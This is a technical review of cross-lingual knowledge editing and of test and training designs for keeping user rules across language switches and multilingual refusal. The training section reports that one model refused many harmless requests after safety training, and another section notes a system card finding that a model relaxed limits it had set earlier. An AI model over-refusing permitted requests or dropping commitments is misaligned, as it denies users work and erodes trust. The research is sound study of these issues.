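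ReMaKE comes closest to testing whether a correction saved in one language is used in another, but it doesn't involve a user returning for a later session. *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark with 193 memory-search tasks, lists cross-lingual search as something still to add. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) provides long Russian dialogues with a matching English subset, which researchers could use to save a correction in one language and ask about it in the other.

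### How a weight edit works

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes the weights in a part of a layer called the multilayer perceptron, which processes each token's hidden state separately. The last step of that part multiplies a vector k by a matrix of weights W:

v = Wk

ROME treats this step as a kind of lookup table. The key, k, stands for a subject, such as Henning Löhlein. The value, v, carries information about that subject to the rest of the model. To change the birthplace from Bonn to Munich using English text, ROME does the following:

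1. It runs the model on the name after various random pieces of text, and averages the vectors at the name's last token. This gives the English key, k1.
2. It searches for a value, v1, that would make the model answer "Munich".
3. It calculates the change needed, r1 = v1 − Wk1.
4. It adds a small update, ΔW, to the weights.

ΔW = r1 (C⁻¹k1)ᵀ / (k1ᵀC⁻¹k1)

Here C is a matrix that records which directions the model's keys usually take in ordinary text. Using its inverse steers the update away from the most common directions, to limit the damage to other facts. When the new weights meet the English key, the fraction works out to exactly 1, so the update adds r1 and the output becomes v1:

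(W + ΔW)k1 = Wk1 + r1 = v1

Two later methods build on this. MEMIT edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit also removes the parts of the update that lie in directions existing keys use heavily.

### What happens when the question is in Hindi

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, tested all three methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They made their edits in English, using CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true facts with false ones. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the new answer became more likely than the old one.

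| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97 | 90 | 59 | 54 | 58 |
| ROME | 51 | 73 | 50 | 47 | 34 |
| MEMIT | 5 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 1 |

This test is lenient, because a third answer could be likelier than the two it compares. Measured against MEMIT's scores, AlphaEdit's English edits changed the model's preference in around half of the cases in the three distant languages, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. MEMIT barely worked here even in English, so its scores show roughly what happens with almost no edit. That makes them a better baseline than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

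To see why an edit might only partly carry over, suppose that k2 is the key for the same person in Hindi. The name is in a different script and the surrounding words are different, so k2 differs from k1. Applying the edited weights to it gives:

(W + ΔW)k2 = Wk2 + αr1

α = (k1ᵀC⁻¹k2) / (k1ᵀC⁻¹k1)

The number α is the fraction of the English change that carries over to the Hindi question. It would be 1 if the keys were identical, and it is 0 if they share nothing in the directions the update uses.

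An edit made in Hindi would have aimed for its own value, v2, which needs a change of r2 = v2 − Wk2. Subtracting what the English edit delivers leaves the gap:

g = v2 − (W + ΔW)k2 = r2 − αr1

Part of r2 may point the same way as r1, and the rest is at right angles to it. If γ is the size of the part along r1, then:

r2 = γr1 + r⊥, where γ = (r2 · r1) / |r1|²

g = (γ − α)r1 + r⊥

Because the two parts of g are at right angles, their squares add up, as in Pythagoras's theorem:

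|g|² / |r1|² = (γ − α)² + |r⊥|² / |r1|²

For example, let r1 = (1, 0), r2 = (0.5, 0.8) and α = 0.4. The English edit delivers (0.4, 0), so the gap is (0.1, 0.8) and its squared length is 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.65. Making the English edit 25% stronger would deliver (0.5, 0) and remove the 0.01. The other 0.64 would remain at any strength, because the English edit doesn't change the second coordinate.

### How much does the gap explain?

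In real edits, the part at right angles is much larger. The next table gives the averages Verma and colleagues measured for ROME at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is a rough calculation from those averages.

| From English to | α | γ | Right-angle part, relative to r1 | Share of the squared gap at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.913 | 93% |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.901 | 95% |
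| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.882 | 96% |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.297 | 0.966 | 95% |

Choosing a different layer doesn't solve the problem. For 82 facts, the researchers picked whichever of seven layers gave the smallest right-angle part, and that part still averaged between 0.77 and 0.80. They also tried to predict r2 from r1 using three statistical methods, but none explained more than 4% of the variation. An editor that uses only the English change therefore has little information about r2. One that also used the Hindi key or the question's text might do better.

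The right-angle part was slightly larger in German than in Hindi and Urdu, though, so it doesn't explain why German did so much better. The amount of the English edit that carries over, α, fits that difference better. But ROME did worse in Chinese than in Hindi, even though α was higher in Chinese.

The researchers tried to fix the problem by training the model further to make its hidden states for the same subject more alike across languages, but the results were mixed. The training raised α from 0.015 to 0.517 in Urdu and from 0.212 to 0.858 in German. ROME's success rate then rose from 47% to 59% in Urdu and from 34% to 40% in Chinese, hardly changed in Hindi, and fell from 73% to 61% in German. The training also lowered the model's score on a general test of language understanding by 4 to 8 points.

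By the formula, Urdu edits should have got worse, because α went far past γ and the right-angle part also grew, raising the squared gap from about 0.81 to 0.97. German edits worked less often even though their squared gap fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. These figures use averages, and the training changed the model in other ways, but they suggest that a smaller gap doesn't reliably mean a better edit.

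This is probably because r2 is only one of many changes that could produce the right answer in Hindi. An English edit could differ greatly from r2 and still make "Munich" likelier than "Bonn". Verma and colleagues show that a small gap should mean little loss compared with an edit made in the other language, but they don't claim that a large gap must mean a large loss. Across individual edits, the correlation between gap size and loss was only 0.11 to 0.22.

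The derivation explains well how an English edit affects a Hindi question at the edited layer, but it predicts the model's final answer poorly. The detailed measurements come from ROME, which made the new answer more likely in only about half of the English cases. AlphaEdit, which worked much better, may have succeeded in German despite a similar mismatch.

### Separate edits that sometimes transfer

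Other studies seem to disagree about whether edits transfer at all. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) found that existing methods had trouble carrying edits between English and Chinese. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, reached a stronger conclusion about the same two languages. They wrote 1,010 facts in Chinese, to avoid the awkward wording and foreign names of translated tests, and then made English versions.

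The table shows how well Llama 3 8B reproduced the new answers after 1,000 MEMIT edits in one language or the same edits in both.

| Language of the edits | Score in Chinese (%) | Score in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 |
| English | 44.4 | 75.5 |
| Both | 63.2 | 72.7 |

The 44.4% probably doesn't show substantial transfer from English to Chinese, because the score counts matching tokens and a wrong answer can earn partial credit. The table has no scores for the unedited model, but another method, PMET, seems to have hardly changed the model, since it scored 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English whichever language the edits were in. MEMIT's scores in the language without edits are almost the same as PMET's, so there was little or no transfer in either direction.

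Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes from editing in Chinese and in English. The two changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.027 to 0.042, where 0 means they are at right angles. Editing in both languages produced a change almost exactly equal to the sum of the two separate changes.

Even with such a low figure, the two edits can push the output in partly similar directions. For a single fact edited with ROME, the similarity between two weight changes is the similarity between their r vectors multiplied by the similarity between their keys, so values of 0.3 and 0.1 would give 0.03. The averages in the ROME table imply a similarity of about 0.3 between the English and Chinese r vectors. The comparison covers only one layer, one editing method and two languages.

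Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025) report more transfer in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*. Their method, LangEdit, edits facts in one language after another. To stop edits in different languages from damaging each other, it keeps each new update out of the directions that earlier updates used. In a separate experiment, they edited facts in Llama 3 8B and then asked it about them in languages that those edits had not used.

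| Language of the question | Unedited model (%) | After edits in other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| German | 30.2 | 58.1 |
| Dutch | 30.6 | 56.3 |
| French | 31.5 | 56.4 |
| Spanish | 31.7 | 55.9 |

The gains of 24 to 28 points are clear evidence of transfer, and the unedited scores make them easier to trust than the figures in CLM-Bench. These gains are about half the gain from editing directly in each language, which raised the average from 31% to 83% in the main experiment.

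However, the researchers tested French with Spanish, and English with German and Dutch. These languages share an alphabet and many names, so the keys may be similar and the answer may be spelled the same way. In the researchers' example, the English edit makes Carl Sagan an employee of the BBC, and the answer to the Spanish question is also "BBC". The researchers also didn't run other editing methods for comparison, so the transfer may have nothing to do with how LangEdit separates its updates.

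The results are therefore compatible. Edits transferred moderately well between related European languages and poorly between English and Chinese. AlphaEdit's results in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese fall in between. Differences in script can't be the only reason transfer varies, since ROME's English edits on Llama 2 worked 16% of the time in German but only 1.2% in Turkish, which also uses Latin letters.

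For now, a developer who needs an edit to work in Chinese should probably make it in Chinese as well. In CLM-Bench, when MEMIT was used to make edits in both languages together, they worked almost as well in each language as edits made separately. But repeating this for many facts and languages can damage a model. After 2,400 edits across six languages with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the edited facts was 1.5%. Accuracy was 82.5% with LangEdit and 80.3% with AlphaEdit, but the model's average score on other multilingual tasks fell from 69.3 to 66.2 with LangEdit and to 60.6 with AlphaEdit.

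Another approach is to train the model to apply edits made in one language to the others. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) reports an average improvement of 8.19% from training on matching edits in different languages.

### Why a failed edit doesn't mean a failed conversation

If α is close to zero, a weight edit made in English has almost no effect on answers in Hindi. A correction made in conversation doesn't depend on matching keys, because its words are still in the model's input.

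Wang and colleagues found that whether Llama 2 applied an English correction in Russian depended heavily on how the correction was made. For the same facts, an English weight edit produced the new answer to 0.1% of Russian questions, while an English correction retrieved into the prompt with bilingual examples produced it for 62.6%. A test of the weight edit alone would have suggested that the model couldn't apply English corrections in Russian at all.

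Corrections in conversation can fail for two reasons that experiments with weight edits can't measure, because the editor always specifies the subject and the new answer. The model may have repeated the old answer several times in Hindi before the user corrected it in English, which gives it more text to copy from. The correction may also be vague, as when the user writes "No, the later one" and the model has to work out which of two meetings that means before it can give the right time in Hindi.

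They are even less informative about rules. ROME needs a subject, such as a person's name, to supply the key. A user who says "No, I meant four words per item, not per list" names no such subject, and the correction has to apply to lists on any topic.

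## How can a test isolate the effect of the language change?

When a model breaks a rule given in English after the user switches to Spanish, the switch is only one possible cause. The model may follow rules less well in Spanish even without a switch, or the content of the new question may have caused the failure. A bad translation may have changed the rule, and some failures happen at random. A good test has to rule out these other causes or measure them separately.

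### Crossing the languages

Suppose each test conversation has three parts: a message that sets a rule, several turns that never repeat the rule, and a final request that the model must answer while following it. Each part can be in English or Spanish, which gives eight versions. The pass rates in this table are invented.

| Rule | Middle turns | Final request | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | 90% |
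| English | English | Spanish | 78% |
| English | Spanish | Spanish | 80% |
| English | Spanish | English | 88% |
| Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | 84% |
| Spanish | Spanish | English | 82% |
| Spanish | English | English | 84% |
| Spanish | English | Spanish | 82% |

Two versions stay in one language and provide the baselines. The other six vary the direction, timing and number of switches.

The average pass rate is 86% when the rule and the final request are in the same language and 81% when they are in different languages, so the mismatch lowers the pass rate by 5 points. Weakness in Spanish can't explain this gap, because both conditions use each language equally often for the rule and equally often for the final request. The number of switches can't explain it either, since both conditions average one per conversation.

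In the table, a recent switch also lowers the average by 2 points, from 84.5% when the user doesn't change language just before the final request to 82.5% when they do. The two losses would need different remedies. A loss from a recent switch should fade after a few turns, while a loss from a mismatch could last as long as the user keeps writing in Spanish, and translating the rule might help. The existing switching experiment can't separate the two because its users always change language in the final message.

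Testers should also vary the length of the middle part. Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro returned to English with the user in 82.4% of conversations with three to five turns, but only 60.9% of those with eleven or more. Length may not be the cause, because the short and long conversations also had different content. Testers could check by adding turns to the same conversation.

A test should include some language pairs without English. In four switches between other languages, such as Arabic to Spanish, GPT-5's accuracy was about 3 to 8 points below the average of its two single-language scores. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed within about a point of its own average. These were single runs, but they suggest that GPT-5's loss of accuracy after a return to English may not be specific to English.

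### Ruling out ordinary distraction

People often change language and topic together, as the students in Curaçao and Aruba did when they talked about local food. A test therefore needs conversations in which only the topic changes, only the language changes, both change, or neither does.

Suppose a model keeps the rule 90% of the time when nothing changes, 84% with a new topic, 85% with a new language and 79% with both. The language change lowers the rate by 5 percentage points whether or not the topic changes, so it has an effect of its own. If the rate with both changes were 84%, the new language would have no effect beyond that of the new topic.

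The middle turns can also remind the model of the rule. Zhu and Yuan kept the vocabulary overlap between the rule and later messages below 5% to prevent accidental reminders. Language-switching tests need this check even more, because a shared word like "list" would be a reminder in the all-English version but disappear when the later message is in Spanish. Testers should check the overlap before translating, since a Spanish paraphrase of an English rule may share no words with it.

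Earlier replies can also remind the model what form to use, so if they contain short list items, it can copy them without using the rule. Replacing the rule with neutral text while keeping the replies would show how often this happens. Testers also have to choose whether to write those replies in advance. Using the same prewritten replies keeps the versions comparable, but then the model has never followed the rule itself.

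A second experiment could let the model write its own replies up to the switch. Testers would then copy the conversation and continue one copy with a message in English and the other with the same message in Spanish. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* uses a similar set-up for handovers between models, in which one model writes every reply except the last and another model writes the last. It tests every pair of models in both orders.

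### A bad rule and a good one

The rules should mean the same thing in every language, and a program should check them where possible. A four-word limit meets neither requirement in Chinese. The translator has to choose between 四个词 (four words) and 四个字 (four characters), and the second is much stricter.

Suppose the translator chooses words as the unit of length and the model writes 照顾好自己的家人 (take good care of your family). This item has four words if 照顾好 ("take good care of") counts as one, and five if 照顾 and 好 are separate. Programs that divide Chinese text into words can differ on such cases. A checker made for English, which splits text at spaces, would count only one word. It would pass almost any Chinese item, however long, so switching to Chinese would seem to improve compliance.

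Other rules cause similar trouble. Zeng and colleagues cite a rule to use the word "sneaker" at least ten times, and report that they often had to adjust translated keywords by hand. They also warn about rules that require the passive voice, which works differently in Japanese and Turkish.

A ban on naming a product works much better. Suppose a user lists four laptops, including the fictional Veltrix 300, and writes, "From now on, never write the name Veltrix." Several turns later, the user asks for a comparison of the laptops. A good answer compares the other three. A program can check that their names appear and that "Veltrix" doesn't, whatever language the answer is in. It has to look for the other names because a refusal or an empty reply would also avoid the banned one.

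Without the ban, a model would probably name all four laptops, so a ban that holds would have a large effect. Translators should leave the names in Latin letters. Moon and colleagues did the same with the phrase "Access Granted" in all six of their languages, so that differences in wording or spelling couldn't affect the score. The program should still search for spellings in other scripts, such as "Велтрикс", in case the model converts the name.

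A model might write "I've left out the Veltrix, as you asked", which breaks this rule as worded but might not bother the user. Testers should decide how to score such borderline replies before they see any results.

The test needs many different rules, because a single rule can give odd results, as the to-do list rule did in Mason's experiment. XIH-Bench includes other rules that work across languages, such as writing exactly three bullet points or putting the whole answer in JSON. Moon and colleagues also adapted their checking program to each language's commas and quotation marks. Word limits are too common in real use to leave out, but they belong in a separate set for languages like English and Spanish, where people count words the same way.

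### Rules that the user withdraws

If every rule stayed in force, a model that never dropped a rule would get a perfect score. So in half of the conversations, the user should lift the ban before the final request, sometimes in the language the rule was given in and sometimes in the other. The final request can stay the same, but the model should compare three laptops if the ban is in force and all four if the user has lifted it.

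balanced score = (pass rate with the rule in force + pass rate after withdrawal) / 2

A model that always keeps the ban would score 100% when the ban is active and 0% when it has been cancelled, for a balanced score of 50%. A model that always ignores the ban would also get 50%, with the two rates reversed. Testers should also report the two rates separately, because a language switch could make a model drop active rules, keep cancelled ones, or both.

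The message that lifts the ban names the Veltrix again, and that alone could make the model more likely to include it. The other half of the conversations should therefore mention the laptop at the same point without lifting the ban, as in "My brother has a Veltrix."

### Testing recall without giving a reminder

As in StateTrack-Bench, testers should ask about the rule in a separate copy of the conversation. They should compare recall and compliance within each conversation, because averages can hide a mismatch. If a model restates the rule in 90% of conversations and follows it in 90%, it may fail at both in the same 10%. Or the failures may fall in different conversations, so that the model breaks the rule in 10% despite being able to restate it, and follows it in another 10% without being able to restate it. Zhu and Yuan count these two mismatches separately, so they can't cancel out.

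After the conversation switches from English to Spanish, the tester should ask the model to recall the rule, using English in one copy of the conversation and Spanish in another. If the model restates the rule only when asked in English, it may have trouble finding the rule from Spanish, not just applying it.

### Checking translations and judges

Translation errors are common enough to affect the result. Kim and colleagues used Google Translate and had GPT-4o-mini check every turn, which led to corrections in 1,047 of 5,840 turns (17.9%). Their typical conversation has seven turns, so if the errors were spread at random, about three-quarters of them would contain at least one error. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult conversations.

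GPT-4o-mini may have missed some errors or changed text that was already fine. Native speakers checked only ten translations each in Spanish and Chinese, and none in German or Arabic. One error they found was the translation of "grounding techniques" (exercises that calm anxiety) as "técnicas de conexión a tierra", which refers to electrical earthing.

Two native speakers per language should check every rule, cancellation and final request, since an error there can change the right answer. They may only need to check a sample of the middle turns. Testers could also translate some English conversations into Spanish and back, then run the result as another all-English version. If the model does worse on the back-translated version than on the original, translation is causing some of the failures. Writing half of the conversations in Spanish first would keep English from always having the more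 natural wording.

The programs that check answers need the same scrutiny. Zeng and colleagues had a model sort failed answers by whether the cause was a real mistake by the model under test, a faulty instruction or a faulty check, and people then inspected the cases it flagged. Testers should also inspect some of the answers that pass, because a Chinese word counter that accepts everything would produce no failures to inspect.

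Some rules, such as one about tone, need a human or a language model as judge. Suppose a model keeps such a rule 80% of the time in both languages, but the judge wrongly passes 5% of the bad replies in English and 15% in Spanish. The model would then score 81% in English and 83% in Spanish, a difference due only to the judge. Native speakers should therefore score a sample from every version without knowing which version each reply came from. For their persona conflicts, Moon and colleagues gave the judge both descriptions in English, in random order, whatever the language of the reply.

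### How many conversations are enough?

The existing experiment has only 69 conversations about standing instructions. If a model passes 55% of them, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the score, is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 69) ≈ 0.06

That is 6 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 12 points in each direction. A 5-point loss could easily go unnoticed.

Comparing the same conversation with and without a switch is more precise, because some conversations are harder than others whatever the language. The number of pairs needed depends on d, the loss that testers want to detect, and q, the share of pairs in which one version passes and the other fails:

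n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. To detect a 5-point loss when 20% of pairs differ:

n = (0.877 + 0.373)² / 0.05² ≈ 625

With only 69 pairs, the loss would have to be about 15 points to have the same chance of detection.

The 20% figure is realistic. When Kim and colleagues ran each conversation three times, the verdict varied for 33.5% of GPT-5's conversations and 22.5% of Gemini's. Only two verdicts are possible, so in each of these conversations one run differs from the other two, and two of the three pairs of runs disagree. Any two runs would therefore differ on about 22% of conversations for GPT-5 and 15% for Gemini, even if nothing changed between them. A test of a model as variable as GPT-5 would need slightly more than 625 pairs.

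A simple comparison of 625 pairs takes 1,250 replies. Running all eight versions of each conversation needn't take more, because each conversation supplies four replies with matching languages and four with mismatched ones. If the disagreement between versions is mostly random, about 155 conversations, or 1,240 replies, would measure the average effect of a mismatch about as precisely. Measuring the effect in one direction alone, such as Spanish to English, would still take about 625 pairs.

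These numbers assume that the conversations are independent, but several conversations with the same rule may fail for the same reason. A standard correction multiplies the sample by:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of conversations per rule, and r is the correlation between the results of conversations that share a rule. If r is 0.05, using 25 conversations per rule would raise the number of pairs needed from 625 to 1,375, while using five would raise it only to 750. Writing more rules is therefore better than reusing a few.

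The analysis should also account for this grouping. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* estimates its uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole conversations at random and recalculates the scores. A switching test could draw whole rules instead. Testers should choose their main comparison in advance, because five models, four languages and two directions make 40 comparisons, and about two of those would look significant by chance even if switching had no effect.

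### What developers test now

Developers publish some multilingual results, but these don't show whether a commitment still binds a model after the language changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports an average accuracy of 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages and 93.0% on another in 11 languages, most of them Indian. These scores measure the model's knowledge across languages, not whether it keeps a user's rules. Anthropic also tested harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, but each request stood alone, so the model had no earlier commitment to keep.

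The multi-turn safety tests in the same document are more relevant, though Anthropic doesn't say which languages they use. Reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. Switching languages might make that more likely. The tests would be easy to adapt to check this, because another Claude model plays the user from a written description of the user's aims and tactics, and Anthropic could add an instruction to change language at a certain turn.

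OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a robustness score of 99.99% for cases where a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI does not break this score down by language. The test measures only whether the model resists these attempts, not whether it lets users change their own rules.

No developer or outside evaluator appears to have published a test of language switches on these models or their successors, which Anthropic released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

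Outside evaluators could start with existing material, for example by joining the English opening of a conversation from the speech benchmark to its Thai ending. The benchmark's ten languages allow 90 ordered pairs without any new translation, although someone would have to check that names and places still match. Only 95 of the conversations test whether a model retains an instruction. That is too few to detect a 5-point loss in a single language pair, but it would make a good pilot.

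## Can training make a model keep rules whatever the language?

Such training would aim for language-invariant adherence, meaning the model follows a rule equally reliably whatever language the rule, the later messages and the reply are in. No published study seems to have trained a model for this directly, but researchers have trained models to refuse harmful requests in many languages, give matching answers across languages, reply in the right language, and keep track of rules that a user changes. Training changes the weights once, so its side effects stay in the model, whereas CANVAS adjusts hidden states each time the model runs.

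### Refusals in languages the training left out

Refusing harmful requests is a commitment that models learn in training. If they keep it in languages outside the training data, they might keep other trained habits in those languages too.

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started from versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused harmful requests. They trained these models on pairs of answers, one a refusal and the other harmful, in up to 12 European languages. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the refusal in each pair more likely relative to the harmful answer. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered, averaged over the 12 languages.

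| Training data | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| English only (2,889 pairs) | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| The 11 other languages (31,779 pairs) | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| All 12 languages (34,668 pairs) | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Training on English pairs alone removed more than 90% of the harmful answers. Training without any English also reduced harmful answers in English, from 74.7% to 2.5% for the 8B model.

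Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough, but only their results for the larger model support this. That model still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian after English-only training, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. The smaller model did slightly better with English-only training. The 12-language set was also 12 times as large as the English set, so the larger model may have improved because of the extra data rather than the extra languages.

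In *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026), Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag tested many more languages. They built training data in 44 languages from English templates, pairing each harmful request with a harmless one in nearly the same words, which the model should answer. They first trained the models to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then used DPO on pairs of the models' own answers. They tested the models in the training languages and 16 others. The table gives the percentage of translated harmful requests that the models answered, excluding English.

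| Model | Training languages, before | Training languages, after | 16 other languages, before | 16 other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

The gap between the two groups after training was at most 1.2 points. Some of the 16 languages, such as Catalan and Galician, have a close relative in the training data (Spanish). Basque and Georgian have none, yet Llama's rate fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian. This is good evidence that training a model to follow a rule in some languages can make it follow the rule in others.

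Training doesn't work equally well in every language. Amharic was one of the training languages, but Olmo's rate of harmful answers in it rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The original model may have written Amharic too poorly for its answers to count as harmful. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, similarly found that one model's internal representation of refusal carried over well only from languages where the model already refused fairly reliably. *One Anchor for All* (2026) updates only the neurons that a model uses for safety in several languages. It reports that English training data then improved safety in languages outside the training set.

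Multilingual training data doesn't have to include written answers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that uses only the questions from a safety test in ten languages.

### What the refusal training cost

Training made Olmo refuse too many harmless requests, but only outside English. Before training, it refused 2.7% of the harmless twins in other languages. Supervised training raised this to 28.4%, and DPO brought it down to 19.8%. In English, the rate stayed at about 10%. After training, Apertus refused 6.3% of harmless requests, down from 10.3%. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

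The training also weakened other skills. Llama's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. General instruction data made up 73.5% of the supervised training mix. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the untuned version of Apertus scored 67.8% after supervised training on the full mix, but only 46.8% after training on the safety data alone. Training a model only to keep rules across languages might therefore make it worse at following instructions in general.

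All of these tests used single requests, so none involved a language switch. They also tested refusal, which is the same behaviour every time, whereas a user can invent a new rule in any conversation. To keep a new rule, the model must have learned a general habit of applying rules from earlier in the conversation. The refusal studies make it plausible that this habit would transfer between languages, but they don't test it.

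### Making answers match

A second approach trains a model to give the same answer in different languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues introduced one such method, direct consistency optimisation (DCO), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (March 2026). DCO requires translated questions and candidate answers, but not labels showing which answers are correct.

The objective has two parts. One rewards answers that the original model would also favour if someone translated the question, asked it in the other language and translated the answer back. The other penalises the new model for moving away from the original. Suppose the languages are English and Swahili, and let E and S be the original model's probabilities for an answer in each. With perfect translation, the best possible result is:

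new English probability ∝ E × Sᵃ

new Swahili probability ∝ S × Eᵇ

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The weights a and b set how strongly each language moves towards the other.

The main formal result is that the new model ranks the answers identically in both languages if translation is perfectly reversible and a × b = 1. Raising the Swahili expression to the power a shows why:

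(S × Eᵇ)ᵃ = Sᵃ × Eᵃᵇ = Sᵃ × E

This is the English expression. The model may be more confident in one language than in the other, but its first choice is the same in both. Liu and colleagues also prove that DCO has this optimum. DCO trains the model to match the target scores directly, which avoids generating new answers at every step. A real model only approaches the optimum, and real translation isn't perfectly reversible.

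In this invented example, the question is the capital of Australia and both weights are 1.

| Answer | English before | Swahili before | Both languages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 70% | 30% | 64% |
| Sydney | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Melbourne | 10% | 20% | 6% |

The model was more confident in English, so it settled on its English answer, which happened to be right. If it had been 70% sure of Sydney in English and had leaned towards Canberra in Swahili, the same arithmetic would have made it wrong in both languages.

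With a = 0.1 and b = 10, the English probabilities in the table would hardly change, while the Swahili probability of Canberra would rise to almost 100%. A developer can therefore use the weights to choose which language's probabilities move towards the other's. Liu and colleagues tested three settings on general knowledge questions, using a consistency score that compares how a model ranks the candidate answers in each language. The score started at 49.4.

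| Setting | Change in English accuracy (points) | Change in Swahili accuracy (points) | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −4.8 | +2.3 | 59.2 |
| Swahili moves towards English | about 0 | +4.2 | 56.6 |
| English moves towards Swahili | −11.7 | +0.2 | 59.5 |

Of the three settings, the one that reduced accuracy the most also had the highest consistency, so a developer who looked only at consistency would have chosen it.

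Training with DCO on 12 languages at once raised the consistency of five models by 2.7 to 10.6 points without lowering any model's average accuracy. The effect also spread to other subjects, as one model trained on 390 economics questions became about 11 points more consistent in anatomy, genetics and mathematics.

### No method won on every measure

DCO compares candidate answers, but a model that has to keep a rule usually writes free-form text. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gains remain when there are no candidates to compare. They built a set of 58,807 facts in 12 languages and trained two 7-billion-parameter models in four ways. The models were OLMo-2, which had learned mostly from English text, and Qwen2.5, which had learned from a more multilingual mix.

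Supervised training taught the models the correct answers in each language. DCO worked as above. CM-Align used the model's own English answers as a guide for the other languages. The fourth method was a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the better ones more likely. Here, each attempt consisted of 12 answers to the same question, one per language:

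reward = correct answers − 0.5 × invalid answers + 1 if all 12 are correct

The table shows the change in points from each untrained model. An invalid answer is one that isn't among the options. Accuracy covers the nine languages with the most training text, and consistency is again measured by comparing rankings. The last two columns are from a test in which the models wrote the answers themselves.

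| Model and method | Accuracy | Consistency | Written answers, trained languages | Written answers, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, supervised | +4.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| OLMo-2, DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| OLMo-2, CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| OLMo-2, GRPO | +2.7 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5, supervised | +6.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5, DCO | +5.2 | +5.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
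| Qwen2.5, CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5, GRPO | +5.2 | +1.6 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

Supervised training gave the highest accuracy, and DCO gave the highest consistency. But DCO did not improve Qwen's written answers. GRPO improved those most, including in ten languages left out of its training. CM-Align worked best for OLMo-2's written answers, probably because English is a good reference for a model that is strongest in English.

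For rule-keeping, the last two columns matter most. GRPO is also practical because it needs only a way to score replies, and a program can check many rules.

DCO made some mistakes more consistent. The share of facts that OLMo-2 got right in all 12 languages rose from 1.7% to 6.4%, while the share it got consistently wrong rose from 1.5% to 4.1%. GRPO, which rewards only correct answers, didn't increase the share of consistent errors in either model, but it increased the share of facts that were right in every language by far less.

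The GRPO reward can also fail to teach a model anything about the difference between languages. If the model always answers a question correctly in English and always picks a wrong option in Swahili, every attempt gets the same total, so there is no better attempt to learn from. This kind of training works only when the model sometimes succeeds in the weaker language.

Training on more translated text is not a substitute for these methods. Von Rad and colleagues also continued the models' original training on 235.5 million tokens of parallel text, mostly translated talks. The scores for Qwen's written answers then fell by 8.8 points in the trained languages and 12.0 in the new ones.

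### Mixing languages in the training text

Mixed-language text might still help if it comes earlier in training. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained very small models from scratch on about 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. Another language model had edited two-thirds of the text, translating single words in one part and whole sentences in another. Training started with the text with mixed words, then moved to mixed sentences, and then to ordinary text in one language at a time.

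The mixing had a large effect on the models' hidden states. The researchers compared a sentence's hidden states with those of 997 sentences in another language. Between English and Chinese, the closest match was the correct translation 61.4% of the time, compared with 5.5% for models trained on the same documents without the mixing. The improvement lasted through the final stage of training on single-language text. Inserting random foreign words didn't produce it, so the mixed sentences had to make sense.

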